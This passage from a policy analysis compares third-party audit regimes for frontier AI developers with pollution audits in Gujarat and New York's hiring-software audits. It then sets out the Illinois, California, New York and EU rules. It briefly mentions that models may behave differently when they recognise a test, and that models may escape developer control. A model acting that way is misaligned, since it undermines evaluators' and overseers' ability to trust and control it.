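The assurance levels grade the evidence but do not oblige a company to act on it. Under the proposal, the board and relevant executives receive the full report, with recommendations, and the public gets a summary, but the company could still launch the model immediately afterward. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes the general point that audits produce information for others to use and do not guarantee accountability.

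Homewood and colleagues come closer to a binding consequence, because a company could agree before the review which work to delay if it failed the review. But the company would choose those conditions and could decide which of the reviewer's findings to accept. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose are stricter, because a team that failed repeatedly would have its permission to release anything suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases.

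An auditor hoping for repeat business may also soften its findings, so AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. AAL-1 and AAL-2 have no such requirement, although Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026.

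## Two tests of mandated private audits: Gujarat factories and New York hiring software

In most industries that use outside auditors, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. Two audit systems outside frontier AI have produced measured results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid, then checked whether the auditors reported more honestly. New York City requires employers to commission audits of hiring software, but largely lets them decide whether the requirement applies.

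### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. If a factory sent no report, the regulator could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

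Judging by their prices, many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review, and factory owners had gone to court to try to end the scheme because nobody followed up on the reports.

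### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
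3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some factories in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

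| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously clean. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found that 59% of all the factories were over it.

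The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that some continued. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at factories in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

The factories responded too, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the factories' legal limit was 30.

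Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group increase the estimated effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

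They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including some of the spending on pollution control, and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every factory in the reformed group had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, the factories could keep looking for lenient ones. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings.

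The pay for accuracy started a year later, so a weaker before-and-after comparison is possible. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began, even though actual pollution was probably falling. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

The results therefore support the whole package but provide little evidence about the effect of changing only who pays. They also cover just two years, and over a longer period the people taking the repeat measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

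The reform also did not get more factories to submit audits. In both groups, roughly three in ten filed no report in a given year, usually claiming that the rules did not cover them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the ordinary system, these included especially dirty factories. In New York, this kind of opting out became the main problem.

### Which hiring tools New York's law covers

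New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias. They must also post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the result.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

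A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, the employer must do one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other factor
- use the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had supported

Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs. The law covers the first bank, which gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test, but not the second, which weights all three equally. Candidates cannot see which weighting a bank uses, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

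The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. But a candidate who never receives a notice has little reason to complain. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, reported no known complaints as of its publication.

Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a bad ratio could help someone bring one. An employer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that breaking the law is safer than complying.

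### The search for published audits

Researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

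They found bias audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 26 employers answered the emails, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

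The 95% of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law. They might not use hiring software, might use it in a way the rules do not cover, or might have hidden the report deep in their websites. Others might be ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

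Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. These good results could come largely from companies choosing which audits to publish. In a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools on the market, and possibly most, fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer removed its audit before the students began searching, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

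Gerchick et al. (2025) did not find many more in a later search. By early November 2024, they had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, roughly ten, had one.

CDT cites the law as an example of a rule that appears too narrow to change employers' behavior. That is plausible, but a broad law with no enforcement could produce equally low numbers. Nobody can say how much each problem contributed without knowing how many employers use covered tools.

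### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary for employers, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. As in Gujarat, a second check of the same material found much that the first had missed,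 although in New York the regulator had done the first check.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints correctly, train staff, write down its procedures, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could help with the problem of scope, because officials would see how much weight an employer gives the software's score.

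The department has also become stronger since the review. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has led it for ten months and has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. He can issue subpoenas, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. These changes make action under Local Law 144 more likely, but that action should be judged by whether more employers publish audits and whether those that failed to publish required audits pay fines.

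### How far the results apply to AI developers

Gujarat already had a regulator with real powers, and the experiment changed who selected and paid the auditors and who checked their work. The results are good evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report. In New York, employers still choose and pay their auditors, but most employers in the study had published no audit, so there was nothing to check for honesty. A law that made AI auditors fully independent could fail in the same way if developers could decide whether it covered them.

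Developers already make similar decisions under their own policies. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not "frontier" enough to need a system card. A legal definition based on something outsiders can measure, such as a company's revenue, would leave developers less room to argue that a requirement doesn't apply. The drafters of the new state audit laws faced the same choice.

The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on measurement. Pollution has an agreed physical measure, so two competent technicians who sample the same pipe in the same way should get similar results. A single difference may be chance, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower across many factories is probably at fault. But two honest evaluators can get different results from the same AI model because they used different testing software, as METR found when it switched its own.

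This makes it hard to pay AI auditors for accuracy, because someone would first have to decide which result was correct. Auditors who earned more for matching a reference test might copy its method, including its mistakes. Much of an AI audit also consists of judgments, such as whether a staff survey is adequate evidence, and these have no correct answer to compare with. Repeat checks would work better for narrow factual questions, such as whether a test gives the same score when someone else reruns it with the same settings, or whether an officer signed an approval before the launch.

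The typical repeat measurement in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, when the factory had changed little. An AI developer might change its filters within ten days, so a second auditor would need access to the earlier version.

Gujarat also had enough factories and auditors for random assignment to work. In the first year, 42 audit firms served the factories in the experiment. AI has far fewer leading developers and qualified evaluators, so a random draw might assign a developer an auditor who lacks the right expertise or has just finished working for a competitor.

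Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields, where auditors need time to learn how a client works. AI development is such a field, but longer assignments would increase the risk of cultural capture that critics see in embedded evaluators. Duflo and colleagues also note that an auditor in a small market may have more to lose from a reputation for leniency, but they cite recent American experience as evidence that reputation alone does not ensure honest reporting.

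The factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. Honest audits of AI companies would probably have less effect if nobody could act on the findings.

### Ways to pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms.

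*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) offers the most detailed alternative, a pooled fund that would both select and pay assessors. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. Even the lowest contribution would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits at Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

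This resembles Gujarat's central pool more closely than the other options do, because developers would control neither the selection nor the payment of auditors. Someone would still need to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality, and that governments set up an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Contributions to the fund would also be voluntary, so a developer unhappy with its audits could stop paying.

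A government could prevent this by turning the contribution into a levy. It would then have to define which companies owe it and which spending counts, and developers would have reason to argue that they fall outside the definition, as New York's employers do.

Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, who could charge audited companies lower premiums. They cite Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when local businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they pay for the accidents. But an AI disaster could affect the whole world at once, which makes it much harder to insure against than a boiler explosion. Koivula and Tlaie think the approach also requires laws that make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require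 their AI suppliers to carry explicit insurance against AI risks.

Governments already fund some testing through the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States. A developer cannot threaten these bodies' income, although a government can cut their budgets or change their priorities. The UK institute also depends on developers for access.

Some evaluators accept no cash from the developers they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for testing Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to be financially independent of it. Such evaluators usually need donations, which Koivula and Tlaie consider too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Even when an evaluator refuses payment, the developer still chooses who evaluates it. METR cannot examine unreleased models or internal records without the developer's permission, and a company that dislikes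 a review can invite someone else next time.

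## Audit duties in Illinois, California and the European Union

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York had already passed safety laws for AI developers, but Illinois went "a significant step further" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The vote was 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

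### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later training that a developer adds to an existing model. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and has some duties. Only "large" frontier developers must commission audits, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the Act as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based.

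These limits leave less to a company's judgment than New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, whose coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives its software. From 1 January 2027, large developers must also register with Illinois's emergency management agency. The state will publish a list of those that have registered, so anyone can check whether a well-known company is missing and ask why.

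The computing limit is harder to check from outside, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used. It is also only a rough guide to danger, since more efficient training can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. Crowell & Moring counts only a handful of models above the limit so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### When the audits begin

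The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. Legislators originally planned to start the duty in 2027, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

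A company's first report may take longer than that to appear, because the Act requires the company to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a company signed a contract in December 2028, its first audit could well appear in mid-2029.

### What the auditor must judge

The auditor judges compliance with one section of the Act, Section 10, which contains most of a large developer's duties. The developer must:

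- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, and then follow it
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework

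"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

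In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describes and explains any material deviation, and recommends ways to improve compliance. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for the rules and the power to enforce them. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.

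Two important duties, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers, fall outside the audit's scope because they are in other sections of the Act. An auditor can therefore give a company a clean report without checking whether it told the state about an incident within the required 72 hours. The auditor must still review the company's procedures for handling incidents, because the framework has to cover them.

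### Access, independence and publication

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An Illinois auditor could therefore legally demand the kind of documents METR used to find Anthropic's miscounted survey answer.

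The Act does not mention access to models or interviews with staff. An auditor can argue that both are necessary, since it is hard to know whether a safety officer has real power without interviewing staff. But a company could answer that "materials" means only documents, and no court or official has settled the question. Depending on the answer, an Illinois audit could resemble either AAL-1 or AAL-2 in the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues.

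In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also earns consulting fees from a developer may audit it.

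In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat's ordinary system. Illinois adopted none of the four reforms tested in Gujarat. Gujarat also required auditors to renew a certification and change clients, and Illinois requires neither. Illinois's audits will be more open to the public than Gujarat's, because anyone will be able to read the auditor's methods and conclusions.

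Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The state officials who enforce the law therefore also receive a redacted report. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removes. The Act gives the auditor no right to tell the public that a redaction was unjustified, though METR has been able to do this with Anthropic's reports. The company must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

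### Penalties

A large developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue.

An unfavourable audit has no automatic effect. The Attorney General would have to read it and decide to bring a case, although the auditor's signed list of deviations would make the case easier to prove. The Act does not let the state delay or withdraw a model on the grounds that an auditor found it unsafe.

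The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that refused its first audit might pay less in penalties than the audit would have cost. However, it would be publicly breaking the law, which companies with large business and government customers have other reasons to avoid.

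### What California requires developers to disclose

Illinois took most of its wording from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 has the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same ten subjects for a safety framework. It too requires a transparency report before or at release, and a company's ordinary system card can meet this requirement. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

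SB 53's requirements on third-party evaluation are mostly about disclosure. A large developer's report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. The developer's framework must also describe its approach to using third parties, but SB 53 does not require any particular approach. The developer need not name the evaluators, describe what access they had or for how long, or publish their findings.

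In 2025 a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require yearly third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, but the final law dropped the requirement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, the audits would have started in 2030, to give a young industry time to grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification the state will be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The first public dispute under SB 53 fits that prediction, since neither reporters nor campaigners could establish whether OpenAI had broken its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

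To keep SB 53's definitions current, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change who the law covers. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies to it.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors rather than developers. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has qualified staff, sound methods and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of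 interest, poor security or misleading reports. An IVO may charge a developer market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the findings.

California's law explicitly makes audits voluntary and does not promise audited companies protection from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive, which gives developers a modest incentive to commission one. An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator McNerney's office, still presents the final law as the first framework of its kind in the country.

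AB 1405 sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without first registering. The independence rules in the enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), are more specific than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not assess its own earlier work for the client.
- People who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months may not work on the audit.
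- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after finishing an audit. The enacted law lets them start the day after, provided they wait until the audit is over to discuss the job, so an auditor who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

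California's AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list any evidence or access that the auditor lacked, which Illinois does not expressly require. The auditor must give the report to the client, but nobody has to publish it, so the list may not reach other readers it could help.

California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and California's register opens a year later. The first Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has few agreed standards yet. California's criteria could fill that gap from the second year on, if Illinois companies choose auditors who meet them.

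### New York and Virginia

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier drafts included third-party audits, but negotiators removed them, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers have nearly the same disclosure duties as in California, but they must report incidents within 72 hours and face the same penalties as in Illinois, $1 million and then $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

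Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how to license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets its training-compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", whatever the developer's revenue, and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules but not under any of the three American state laws.

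The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, not from the AI Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

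Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. Its scores on simple tests must be no higher than the older model's, and the company must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk.
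2. The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could be important while so few groups are qualified. It also gives a company little reason to help train more.

The company reports the results in a Model Report, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can file an interim report and finish the full one within 15 business days. The company includes the evaluators' own reports where available, or explains which exception applied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers disclose to the public as well as to a regulator. Under the Code, signatories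 publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because more training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. Its most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is similarly safe.

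Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model through its API or to its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, roughly a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

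### One release and one update

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the Code. On 1 March 2028 it releases a new flagship model that is above the American computing limit. On 1 June it issues a minor update, a little extra training that makes the model somewhat better at writing software.

| | Illinois | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, release | Public transparency report, including how far outside evaluators were involved | The same | Model Report to the AI Office, with outside evaluation of each systemic risk unless an exception applies |
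| 22 March | Nothing further | Nothing further | Last day for the full Model Report if the company filed an interim one |
| 1 June, update | New transparency report if the company considers the change substantial | The same | Updated Model Report first, if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| About 1 September | Nothing further | Nothing further | Six-monthly Model Report, unless the updated model is similarly safe or another exception applies |
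| Every three months | Confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | The same | No equivalent fixed schedule |
| Once a year | Independent audit of compliance, published with redactions | No required audit | No required outside audit |

Of the three, only the Code requires an outsider to test the model in March. In Illinois and California, the company could report that no outsiders took part.

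The regimes depend most on the company's own judgment for the June update. Illinois and California both require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the company's framework defines when a modification is substantial. If the company sets a high threshold, it can release the update without a new report. The Code has a similar weakness, because the company first decides whether its safety argument has been undermined. But it can delay the question only until the six-month deadline in September. To avoid a new report then, it would have to show that the improvement in coding had not made the model more dangerous, for example by making it better at hacking.

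Suppose the Illinois auditor, the last to report, delivers its findings on 1 November. The audit would cover whether the company published the March report on time, whether its summaries were honest, and whether staff applied the company's own definition to the June update. The public would see a redacted copy by 1 December, nine months after the release and six after the update. By then the company would probably have replaced the model. The finding about the company's decision-making could still be useful, because the same staff and procedures would handle the next release.

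Had all this happened in 2027, Illinois would have required the transparency reports but no audit.

### The cost to smaller developers and auditors

The revenue limit exempts small developers from the audit duty. A start-up that trains a frontier model still has to publish a basic transparency report in all three states, but it does not need a framework or an auditor. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above the limit 0.2% of its revenue, plus the staff time needed to assemble records. Illinois and New York also charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws, and each share could be considerable because only a few companies are on the list.

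The EU's rules set no minimum revenue, so they can apply to smaller companies. The Code partly offsets this by letting small and medium-sized signatories ask the AI Office for help with evaluations.

California's register could burden auditors more than developers. For a 2025 version of the bill, officials estimated that running the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 auditors registered and the estimate still held, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might have to stop doing these audits.

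Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, was confident that there were enough auditors. Rewind 93.5 reported that he pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. But Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on METR, which suggests that specialists, at least, are scarcer than he thought.

### Auditing paperwork or auditing models

Illinois and the EU each require one half of what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. An Illinois auditor must establish whether a company ran the tests for biological weapons risks that it promised in its framework and whether the right person saw the results, but doesn't have to repeat the tests. An evaluator working under the Code must test the model, but need not check whether the company's managers followed their own procedure.

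An Illinois audit could therefore miss poor elicitation, and an evaluation under the Code could miss a skipped approval. A large developer that sells in both Illinois and the European Union and has signed the Code will face both checks, but no law requires the auditor and the evaluator to share findings.

There are practical reasons to audit paperwork. A records check gives a definite answer about a whole year's releases, and it remains useful even if a model behaved differently because it recognised a test. It is also the part of the work that existing accounting firms can do.

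### Companies that write their own rules

Under SB 315, the auditor holds a developer mainly to the developer's own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, but the Act sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. A company can also change its framework and has up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An Illinois auditor would have no authority to condemn a change such as Anthropic's narrowing of its threshold for novel weapons. The auditor can recommend only better ways of ensuring compliance.

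Companies can be punished for breaking their frameworks, so they have a reason to write vague ones. An auditor can do little with a promise to take appropriate measures. California and Illinois require a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate adopted slightly stronger wording that requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

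Legislators had reasons to let companies decide what their frameworks contain. Tests that rule out a danger one year can be useless the next, as Anthropic found with its research tasks, and a threshold in a statute would be much harder to replace than one in a company's framework. The Illinois General Assembly also gave auditors one standard that companies did not write. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor can report a violation if a company's published reassurance contradicts its internal results, even if the company fully followed its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The Code goes further by naming risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, but signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable.

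### Federal override of state law

The Trump administration opposed state laws of this kind before Illinois acted. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to a commentary on Mondaq. The order alone cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a successful court case. SB 53 exempts anything that federal law overrides.

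Supporters of a single national standard object to the growing number of differing state rules, which Levi and colleagues also describe as a compliance problem for developers. So far the rules are fairly similar. California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions almost word for word, and a company could satisfy all three disclosure rules with one system card. The rules differ in their deadlines, registration and fees, and only Illinois requires an audit. The burden would grow if more states required their own audits, each designed differently, because a company might then need several auditors to examine the same records.

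The content of a national standard matters more to outside checking than which government sets it. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the federal model because the law lacks verification. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, the Illinois audit requirement would end before the first report was due.

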